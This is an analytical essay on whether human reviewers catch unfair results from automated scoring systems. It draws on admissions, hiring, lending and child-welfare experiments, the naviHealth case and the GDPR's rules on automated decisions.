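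She then has to treat like cases alike, and she cannot do this from the alerts alone. Under the contract from the earlier example, the limit for two applicants who differ by one place in a ranking of 100 is about 5.3 points. Alexa's gap of 25 is far beyond it. Suppose another applicant, Ben, scores 57, and his counterpart from the university one place lower scores 62. The gap is 5 points, so the monitor raises no alert. Ben misses the threshold of 60, although an almost identical applicant would have reached it. If Unica acts only on the alerts, she lets Alexa in and rejects Ben, even though the same kind of inconsistency put both of them below the threshold.

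Biewer and colleagues acknowledge that fairness may be too vague for a sharp cut-off, and say they set one for practical purposes. Unica can allow for this vagueness by also looking at rejected applicants who are close to both the alarm limit and the threshold. She should also search for other applicants from Alexa's university, including those from earlier years if the program was already in use then.

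Next, she should write down what she did and why. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes an imaginary résumé-review tool that would record the reviewer's concern, the changes she tried and the alternative explanations she considered, so that somebody else could check her work. The paper also gives a reason not to rely on the program's own explanation, which may fluently describe an applicant's leadership potential when the prestige of a university or the applicant's name actually decided the result. For Alexa, the record should include the seven test scores, not just Unica's assessment of them.

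Such records also help with later cases. Biewer and colleagues hope that a reviewer with some experience of the monitor may learn to predict where the program will go wrong. With three alerts a year, she would learn very slowly from her own cases, so she also needs access to her predecessors' cases.

Finally, she has to report the cause to somebody who can act on it. A large number of alerts is one reason to suspend the program, but Biewer and colleagues say that especially concerning cases or patterns can be enough, and Alexa's might be such a case. They add that an organisation may be able to stop using a faulty program only for the people it treats unfairly, rather than abandon it entirely. For example, the university could hold back all rejections of applicants from Alexa's university until the developers have found the fault.

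| Step | Information Unica needs | What this means for Alexa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the counterpart is plausible | The inputs, their scales, and which combinations occur in real life | The counterpart differs by one ranking place |
| Find out which score is out of line | More counterparts, and the limits of the monitor's search | Scores for the universities ranked 37th to 43rd |
| Look for a justifying reason | The purpose of the score, and facts outside the file | Differences between the two degrees |
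| Decide the right outcome | The threshold, the number of places, and what she has the power to change | Whether the next stage has room for her |
| Treat like cases alike | Past cases, and unflagged applicants near the limit | Ben, and others from her university |
| Record the reasons | What a second person would need to check the decision | The test scores, the research and the alternatives considered |
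| Report the cause | Whom to notify, who can suspend the program, and results by protected group | Possible racial discrimination |

### Should she know the applicants' race?

The last row of the table is difficult because someone has to know people's protected attributes, such as race, sex and disability, to find out whether a program disadvantages a protected group.

*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Discrimination is direct when somebody treats a person worse because of a protected attribute, and indirect when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage, as when a job advertisement asks for native English speakers. Unica's program never receives an applicant's race, but it could still discriminate indirectly through the ranking, and nobody would notice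 without knowing who studies at each university. Without that information, Unica would see a strange gap between 40th and 41st place and might attribute it to chance.

But a reviewer who knows an applicant's race may hold it against her. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) cites a field experiment in which employers were more likely to invite an applicant to interview if an otherwise identical résumé had a white-sounding name. The university would gain little by removing race from the program if the reviewer then discriminated by race.

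The dilemma is less serious than it looks when correcting an individual score. To correct Alexa's, Unica needs to know that the program marks down her university for no good reason. This would be unfair to Alexa even if she were one of the university's few white students. Her race matters for the separate question of whether the program disadvantages a group, which an analyst can investigate from the monitor's logs without showing Unica anybody's race.

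This division of labour does not work for every attribute. If a blind applicant did badly because she had to take a printed test, Unica must know that she is blind to understand the result and the reason for treating her differently. It may be best to let applicants decide whether to disclose such facts, and to tell them who will read what they write.

Facts about universities can also influence Unica. Once she knows who attends Alexa's university, she can guess Alexa's race, and she may become too generous or too strict. Before she looks up who studies there, she could write down whether she sees a reason for the gap. If she then changes her mind, a colleague can see what changed it. But people do not easily give up a first opinion, so it would be safer if the colleague also judged the case independently.

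### Does more information make people fairer?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that Unica will decide better if she knows more. Several experiments have tested a similar assumption, using explanations of an AI system's recommendations instead of counterparts, and the results are not encouraging.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 lay people to decide whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Each participant saw 14 biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. Everyone saw the same recommendations. Six were wrong in ways that fit gender stereotypes, with three women professors classified as teachers and three men teachers classified as professors.

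One group saw only the recommendations. For another, the screen highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", as the basis for the recommendation. A third group saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband". (The researchers had trained two models on different vocabularies, so both kinds of explanation were accurate.)

Participants were right 59.5 per cent of the time without explanations, 56.9 per cent with job-related words and 58.0 per cent with gendered words. These differences were not statistically significant. Someone who accepted all 14 recommendations would have been right 57 per cent of the time.

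The explanations did change which mistakes people made. Without them, participants took 41 per cent of the women professors for teachers, but only 22 per cent of the men professors. Explanations that showed gendered words cut this gap from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points, while those that showed job-related words widened it. Schoeffer and colleagues found that the gap narrowed because people became more willing to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one, and somewhat more willing to call a man a teacher. People did not get any better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

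People's view of the system's fairness had a similar effect. Among participants who saw explanations, those who thought the system least fair overrode 52 per cent of its recommendations, and those who thought it fairest overrode 31 per cent. The extra overrides were good and bad in about the same proportion as before. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary for the University of Texas, that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override when the explanation highlighted gender instead of job-related words.

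Unica could react in the same way. After learning who studies at Alexa's university, she may want to overturn every low score from there, including those justified by weak results. She can guard against this by first testing the neighbouring scores to see whether a particular score is out of line, even if the program as a whole seems suspicious.

The experiment by Goyal and colleagues is closer to Alexa's case because it compares bias based openly on gender with bias that works through a person's college. Their 350 participants judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, using an AI system that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw which college the applicant had attended, and the system marked down women's colleges.

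In each set of ten applicants, the system predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. The researchers measured fairness as the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's. Equal rates would score 1, and the system alone scored about 0.67. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction.

The charts made decisions less fair, lowering the ratio by 0.13 when the system used gender and by 0.10 when it used the college. Participants noticed the unfairness only in the gender case. Their written comments suggest that people without charts relied on their own ideas about which colleges were good, while some people with charts adopted the system's assessment. One of them wrote of a woman from a women's college that "The applicant didn't go to a good college".

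Unica's alert shows the monitor that Alexa and Syntbad differ only in their university. A hurried reviewer could conclude that Alexa's university must be worse than its ranking suggests, and treat the evidence of unfairness as a reason for the low score.

After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the system was biased. They also told some of those who saw applicants' colleges which ones mainly women attended. Among people with charts, the two facts together raised the ratio by 0.16 and slightly reduced accuracy. Among people without charts, the same facts made the system seem less fair but did not significantly change decisions. This comparison is less certain because that group had only 48 people, compared with 69 in the group with charts.

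The gain of 0.16 is also less impressive than it sounds, because it is measured from the low point that the charts caused. People who had the charts and both facts did not decide significantly more fairly than people who had neither. Some participants could not remember which colleges were which. Others trusted the system even after the warning, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

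So the university should not count on Unica's curiosity to find the link between a university and race. It could give her the relevant facts with the alert. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) presents a dashboard that might help, called FairAware, which its developers designed with human resources experts. People without technical training can use it to compare four measures of fairness and see how attributes are related.

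The results of a more recent experiment appear more encouraging. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 Americans without legal training decide whether to grant parole. The researchers based the candidates on real cases from Florida, altered so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how racially biased the AI was. The researchers varied the order.

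Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent. But the average difference between a participant's accuracy for black and for white candidates was 26.6 percentage points when they worked alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer.

The number of decisions could produce this pattern by itself. If someone with no racial bias is right 60 per cent of the time and makes 8 decisions, four for each race, luck alone will usually make her more accurate for one race than for the other. The average gap will be about 27 points. With 16 decisions it falls to about 19 points, and with 32 to about 14. The gaps in the experiment are no larger than these. The results are therefore what one would expect from people who had no racial bias at any stage, although the researchers had judged from a simulation beforehand that the unequal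 numbers of decisions would not matter.

They also report that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45 per cent to 63 per cent. The first figure seems too low. Half of the candidates had reoffended and participants were right 60 per cent of the time, so more than half of all refusals must have been correct. The low average probably comes from participants who refused parole to very few people, or to nobody, in their eight decisions.

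Participants found the system harder to use with the charts, rating its ease of use at 65 out of 100, compared with 76 when they worked alone. When asked about the charts, they correctly identified how biased the AI was 65 per cent of the time, and which group it disadvantaged 60 per cent of the time. The charts and recommendations were also artificial, and following them could not have made anybody more accurate.

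None of these experiments gave people what Unica would have. The participants were lay people who worked quickly. In the study by Schoeffer and colleagues, those who saw explanations needed less than 13 minutes for all 14 biographies and the questions afterwards. Unica can spend an hour on one applicant, look things up and run the program again. A counterpart also gives her a specific comparison to investigate, whereas a highlighted word or a bar shows her only what the system used. These advantages might help her do better, but that needs testing. A good test would measure how many of her corrections are right, because the number of corrections and the gap between groups can both improve even if she is only guessing differently.

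### How many hours it takes

Checking all 4,096 applications by hand at ten minutes each would take about 683 hours, or 17 working weeks. Reviewing three alerts at an hour each would take three hours. An hour seems reasonable for Alexa's case, which requires a few runs of the program, some reading about two universities and a written record.

The rest of the job takes longer than the alerts. Suppose Unica also spends 15 minutes on each of 40 applicants like Ben, who fall just short of an alert. That adds ten hours. Reading 50 other randomly chosen files, at ten minutes each, adds about eight more. With the alerts, the total is about 21 hours, which still fits into a week.

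It no longer fits if the monitor raises many more alerts. At a rate of 5 per cent, she would have about 205 cases and 205 hours of work, even before she looked at anybody like Ben. If the university gave her one forty-hour week, she would have less than twelve minutes per case. Reading a file takes ten of those minutes, which leaves no time to find out who studies where. At an hour per case, one week is enough for 40 alerts, or just under 1 per cent of the applicants.

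If the university has too many alerts to handle at once, it would be better to start with the cases in which the outcome is at stake than to loosen the contract. Alexa's counterpart is on the other side of the threshold, so her case is urgent, while Eugene's can wait until the department draws up its list for interviews. Loosening the contract, for instance by allowing gaps of 10 points between near-identical applicants instead of 5, would reduce the number of alerts and save time, but a gap of 8 points would still be unfair and would no longer trigger an alert.

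Unica should also sort the alerts by their likely cause. If 150 of the 205 involve the same stretch of the ranking, she can investigate a few thoroughly and ask the developers to fix the program and rescore everyone. That would take far less time than 150 separate corrections and would also help people like Ben, for whom the monitor never raised an alert.

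## Do reviewers catch and correct unfair results?

A careful reviewer would follow the steps for resolving a flagged score. Whether people manage this in practice depends partly on how hard unfair scores are to find, which depends on how rare they are.

Suppose 1 per cent of the 4,096 scores are unfair, about 41 in all, and Unica checks every file without a monitor. She objects to 70 per cent of the unfair scores and 10 per cent of the fair ones. She therefore makes about 29 correct objections and 406 mistaken ones, so only about 7 per cent of her objections are right. Fair scores are so common that even a modest error rate among them produces far more mistaken objections than correct ones.

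Psychologists and engineers use signal detection theory to analyse tasks in which a person has to tell two things apart. The theory separates her ability to do so from her readiness to object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to detect inaccurate and unfair outputs.

In the theory, this ability is called sensitivity, written d′. It measures how far apart fair and unfair files look to the reviewer on average, in standard deviations. If her impressions of each kind of file follow a bell curve, rates of 70 and 10 per cent correspond to a d′ of about 1.8. With a d′ of zero, she could not tell the two kinds apart.

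Her readiness to object is the response criterion, β. She objects if what she sees in a file is at least β times as likely to come with an unfair score as with a fair one. The β that does the least harm overall is

β = (fair scores / unfair scores) × (harm of a mistaken objection / harm of a missed unfair score)

There are 99 fair scores for each unfair one, so β should be 99 if both mistakes do equal harm. Unica's rates imply a β of only about 2, so by that standard she objects far too readily. If she demanded as much evidence as the formula requires, she would object to three scores and miss 39 of the 41 unfair ones. But the university may consider missing an unfair score much worse than an unnecessary second look. If it is 20 times as bad, β falls to about 5, and she would catch half of the unfair scores but make 150 mistaken objections.

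| How Unica works | Unfair scores caught, of 41 | Mistaken objections | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, β about 2 | 29 | 406 | 7% |
| Alone, β about 5 | 21 | 150 | 12% |
| Alone, β of 99 | 2 | 1 | 64% |
| On flagged files only, β about 2 | 26 | 8 | 76% |

Her ability is the same in every row. The last row assumes a monitor that flags 90 per cent of the unfair scores and 2 per cent of the fair ones, which leaves her with 118 files, 37 of them unfair. Douer and Meyer explain that a reliable alert should make a person readier to accept that something is there, and its absence should make her less ready. The flagged files contain only about two fair scores for each unfair one, so the β that was much too low for the whole pile is now about right.

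This is a strong argument for a monitor, but it relies on Unica's mistakes being independent of the monitor's. If an oddity in the ranking both triggers a false alert and misleads her, she will do worse than the last row suggests.

### Trusting too much, too little or selectively

Whether a reviewer has automation bias depends on what she does when she has evidence that the output is wrong. A high approval rate does not show this bias, because a reviewer who approves all 4,096 scores without reading them is correct on 99 per cent of them.

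*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite information that contradicts it. Unica would make an omission error if she never looked at an unfairly scored applicant because no alert appeared, and a commission error if she rejected an applicant with an excellent file because the score was low.

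People can also trust software too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a system's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as working out what is wrong with an aircraft, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in predictions of what people will do, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong. One example is using admissions data to predict how MBA students will perform, which is close to what Unica's program does. On this evidence, she may be more likely to distrust the program than to follow it blindly.

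Fairness depends less on how often reviewers follow the software than on which people they follow it for. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants in the Netherlands judged teachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

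In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second, with 904 people, confirmed this and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the advice, algorithm or person, made no significant difference.

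Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no selective adherence when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, although people often cite this research as evidence that officials follow algorithms selectively. They suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. If it is right, that alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

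Studies of American judges offer some evidence of selective adherence outside the laboratory. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, which found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. They also cite research on Maryland sentencing recommendations that had been prepared incorrectly. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. A reviewer can therefore be good at catching mistakes in one direction and poor at catching them in the other. Unica will have the same problem if she looks only at applicants below the threshold.

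### Professionals with a fair and a discriminatory adviser

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the largest experiment on whether professionals correct a discriminatory system, recruiting 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Their paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, appeared at ECAI 2024, a European conference on AI.

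To create a pool of applicants whose performance they knew, the researchers had 528 members of the public add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They also gave each person a "loan" that tripled in value and let them repay as much or as little as they liked. The professionals then played employer or lender. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved or how much of the loan the applicant had repaid.

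A third of the professionals chose without AI advice. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI system that used all six facts and favoured men and Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told both AI-advised groups which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. The professionals followed both systems equally and rated them as equally fair. But they did not follow either system closely. Even when the system's grades for two applicants were as far apart as possible, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55 per cent of the time.

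Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. Lenders got back 109 units on average for every 100 they lent, and having advice did not significantly change this. They would have got back 120 by always following the generic system and 115 by always following the fair one. The last two figures probably overstate the software's performance, because it was trained on the same 528 applicants the professionals were choosing between. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it on a separate group.

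People who receive good advice often get worse results than if they had simply followed it. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. The losses occurred in decision tasks, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they are weak evidence about today's models. But if the pattern still holds, reviewers will find it harder to improve accuracy as the software gets better.

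Gaudeul and colleagues give two somewhat different accounts of discrimination in the same data. Professionals who chose alone tended to favour women and Germans. According to the conference paper, the preference for women disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The summary of the researchers' longer report for the European Commission, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), says the same. But the report's detailed results describe a milder effect, in which men were less disadvantaged with either system and a bias against women appeared among male professionals who used the generic one. In both accounts, the generic system made people less likely to choose Italians.

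Group statistics alone cannot show whether reviewers catch unfair results. If reviewers favour women and the software favours men, the two biases can partly cancel out, so that women and men are chosen at similar rates even if nobody has noticed an unfair score. If a university's acceptance rates for women and men converge after it appoints a reviewer, it cannot conclude from this that she is correcting unfair scores.

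Professionals' accounts of their own reviewing are also unreliable. Those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to have followed its recommendations than those who did not. An employer who wants to know whether a reviewer defers to the software will have to look at her decisions, not just ask her.

### "A bank is there to make money"

Interviews with 13 of the participants give some idea of why the warning had so little effect. They made similar choices while thinking aloud, and the interviewers then showed them how the system had reached its recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched the company's strategy. A German finance professional, who remarked that "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," asked whose perspective he was supposed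 to take.

In the experiment, too, the fair system was less accurate. It was right about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for the generic system, by the researchers' own optimistic measure. Professionals earned more if their applicants performed better and nothing extra for treating applicants equally, so someone who noticed that the generic system favoured men might well have followed it anyway. The warning did not lead people to correct the bias, but the experiment can't show whether they failed to see it or saw it and chose to earn more.

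Most interviewees did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also believed they were better than AI at judging individual cases and at seeing how different facts about a person fit together. The experiment did not support that belief, but it was hardly a fair test, because participants had the same six facts as the software and no CV, interview or conversation to draw on.

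*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, published by the Commission's EU Policy Lab, which did the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people who are warned about a system in general but not alerted to particular cases like Unica's.

### Following a biased language model

A later American experiment found that people followed biased advice much more closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés for one job and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified men who were both black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified.

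Participants first chose candidates without advice. In three further rounds, they saw recommendations from what they believed was an AI system. The recommendations favoured neither group in one round, were moderately biased in another, and in a third included every candidate from one group and none from the other. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés, and reversed its direction for half the participants.

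Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to choose more from one group than the other. The table shows how often most of the three were white, according to the researchers' statistical model.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
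| Recommend only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Recommend only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's advice was moderately biased, people chose mostly white candidates about as often as the AI favoured white candidates, and they resisted a little when the bias was extreme. Even people who later said the recommendations were poor had followed them to some extent. For high-status jobs, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white candidates than when there was no AI.

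Participants may have had a sensible reason to follow the AI, so this result is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. The four serious candidates were equally good, so a participant who followed the AI never had to reject a better one. She had little to go on besides the recommendation, and using it to break a tie was reasonable if she thought it might be informative. Having to choose three candidates also magnified the effect. When the AI recommended both white candidates, accepting both produced a white majority whatever the third choice was.

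The European experiment supports this reading. Its applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, and the professionals had their own ideas about what mattered and often ignored the advice. People seem to follow recommendations most closely when they have no other reason to prefer one candidate. Other differences between the studies could also explain the different results, since the American participants were not professional recruiters and nobody had told them that the AI was biased.

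The result is just as worrying for employers if the tie-breaking explanation is correct. Many real applicants are about equally good, so a company that lets a biased system break thousands of ties will end up with a biased workforce, even though each choice looks defensible. A person who sees one shortlist at a time cannot notice the pattern. For this kind of unfairness, a monitor that compares groups would be more useful than a more attentive reviewer.

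Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing. The test measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use similar tests in training. News reports said that taking it first reduced bias by 13 per cent. The order of the tasks did have a significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13 per cent figure was statistically significant. Employers should therefore not rely on the test to protect applicants from biased software.

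Experiments that last half an hour also cannot show what happens to a reviewer after months with the same system. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers instead of helping them think. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no sample or effect sizes, so it is hard to say how large the problem is. But it suggests that if the program scores thousands of applicants correctly before it makes a mistake, Unica may be so used to agreeing with it that she misses the error.

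### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child welfare hotline a program that estimated risk. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. The program combined records on earlier welfare cases, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health into a score from 1 to 20, which was meant to help workers when the call was vague or inconclusive. If the program estimated a particularly high risk that a child would have to be removed from home, the case was a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

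The county later discovered that some live database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the program had calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. Most of the scores workers saw were still correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate what each score should have been and compare it with the one the worker had seen. This gave them a rare chance to observe how people react to real mistakes.

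Workers changed their decisions markedly in response to the county's program. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation if the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The workers could correct for a wrong score without knowing it was wrong, because they had heard the caller and could open the underlying records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) attributes their success to this access to the correct information. If the records showed three earlier reports and the program had counted none, a worker might have decided to investigate because of the three reports, without giving the score much thought. That protects the child just as well, but nobody repairs the program if the workers do not notice that it is broken.

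The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard, because information about a family can change after a call, for instance when the county identifies a different person as the suspected perpetrator. A worker who had already learned this from the caller may appear to have corrected a mistaken score, although the score was not mistaken at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes are unlikely to have affected the scores as much as the faulty queries did.

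For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of decisions and interviewed workers. If the county had followed the score alone, the gap between its investigation rates for black and white children would have been 20 per cent. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. In the interviews, workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and allowed for what the program could not take into account.

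De-Arteaga and colleagues, by contrast, found that the program did not significantly change racial disparities. The two findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers' decisions with the program to their decisions before they had it, while Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with the program to those the program would have made alone, which the county never let it do. Together, the findings suggest that the workers prevented a disparity the program would have caused, and that the remaining disparity was roughly the same as before the program.

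A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions. An investigation can save a child's life, but it can also put an innocent family through months of fear. To judge whether the workers were right to investigate fewer black families than the program would have, we would need to know which children were in danger. The later records cannot fully show this, because they depend on which families the county investigated.

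The program was a simple statistical model, and the workers' main advantage over it was that they had heard the call. A newer system could transcribe and summarise the call for them. If its summary and score left out the same facts, a worker who read only the summary would have no independent information for correcting the score.

### A target of 1 per cent

Employers can also discourage reviewers from correcting results. In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported on nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long an older patient will need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. It belonged to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. The company's case managers, who follow patients' progress in nursing homes, used these estimates.

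According to STAT, which drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees, managers told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the length the algorithm predicted. In 2023 the company tightened this target to 1 per cent, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. If the company measured the target as an average, a case manager could still keep one patient in care longer, but would then have to find another who could leave early.

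Such a target works against the purpose of having a reviewer, because it counts every correction as a failure, including the justified ones. The case managers had clinical training and detailed records, and could find out how a patient was recovering, so they may have had everything else a reviewer needs. Sterz and colleagues would say that the target made it harder for the case managers to have fitting intentions, since they could not protect both the patient and their own jobs.

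UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides who gets care. It says the tool is a guide to help inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. But even if the algorithm's estimate doesn't officially decide coverage, it can still determine the result if employees are punished for departing from it.

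Families of patients sued the company in a federal court in Minnesota the same month. Their complaint alleges that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the first figure does not show that 90 per cent of all denials were wrong. Still, if both figures are right, appeals corrected very few of the mistakes that the case managers let through.

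In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. Those surviving claims rest partly on plan documents that told members clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The ruling means that a company can face legal consequences if it promises people a human decision and then lets software make it, though the ruling did not establish that the allegations are true.

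### What the successful reviewers had

The most important difference between the cases is probably that the call workers in Allegheny County had information the program lacked. The professionals in the European experiment had the same six facts as the software, and the participants in the American experiment had no good reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another. This fits the signal detection example, in which a reviewer's sensitivity limits what she can achieve. Looking longer at the number the program has already used does little to raise that sensitivity.

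Time probably matters too, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies gave some people more time than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely on software more. The Americans had less than a minute for each résumé. A university that gives Unica 30 seconds for each file can't expect her to find out what caused a strange score. With more time but no more information, she might only become more confident in the same judgement.

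Incentives can undo the advantage of better information, as the target at naviHealth suggests, but they can also help. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that people show less automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions. Much depends on which decisions they have to answer for. If the university asked Unica to explain a random sample of all her decisions, not just her overrides, she could no longer avoid explaining herself by agreeing with the program.

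A reviewer also needs the authority to act on what she finds, but she does not need the final say, at least if supervisors are willing to approve her corrections. The call workers corrected wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. Having to get approval may also have helped by prompting workers to explain their reasons, though nobody has tested this.

These conditions are not proven causes. The cases differ in country, task, software and profession, and two successes and three failures are too few to separate one influence from another. Still, they are consistent with a warning from the EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, that just including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. The EDPS says this is often because of poor implementation or people's lack of control over the system.

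### Where the evidence runs out

In laboratory experiments, researchers know which recommendations are unfair because they created the unfairness themselves. They usually make many recommendations unfair, since otherwise they would need a very large number of participants. If only 1 per cent were unfair, someone who reviewed 12 pairs of applicants would most likely never see an unfair recommendation. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how people perform when nearly every recommendation they check is fair, as at Unica. The sessions also last only half an hour, and participants never meet the people they reject.

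Real workplaces have the right conditions for studying reviewers, but usually nobody knows which decisions were correct. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, point out that data about people often record biased events. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more than another, arrest records do not show who committed crimes. Checking for individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly, requires an unbiased test of similarity. Buyl and De Bie argue that anyone who had such a test could use it to build an unbiased program in the first place. An admissions office can therefore use its records to count how often Unica disagreed with the program, but not how often she was right.

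Allegheny County was an exception because its fault was in the calculation, so researchers could work out the correct scores. A correctly calculated score can still be unfair, and recalculating it would not fix that. Few organisations give researchers even this much information. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that such faults are common but that organisations are rarely open about them. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the American experiment, says in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns.

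A university could combine some of the strengths of both methods by testing its own reviewer. It could falsify a few scores, see whether Unica corrects them, and restore the true ones before any letters go out. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons. To measure a detection rate of around 70 per cent to within 10 percentage points, the university would need about 80 false scores. Adding them all in one year would triple the number of unfair scores and make Unica more likely to expect them, so the university should spread them over several years. The test would also measure only how well she detects the kinds of unfairness that somebody at the university had thought of.

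## What does the law require of the human role?

The university may want Unica to catch unfair scores, and it may also have a legal duty to make her role meaningful. Some laws require only that a person take part in the decision. Others also require the person to have authority, competence and information. Hardly any mention enough time or independence from the software's result.

### "Solely" automated decisions

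The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone. In 2017, EU data protection authorities published joint guidelines on Article 22 that include university admissions among their examples of significant decisions.

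The authorities read the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. Software may decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

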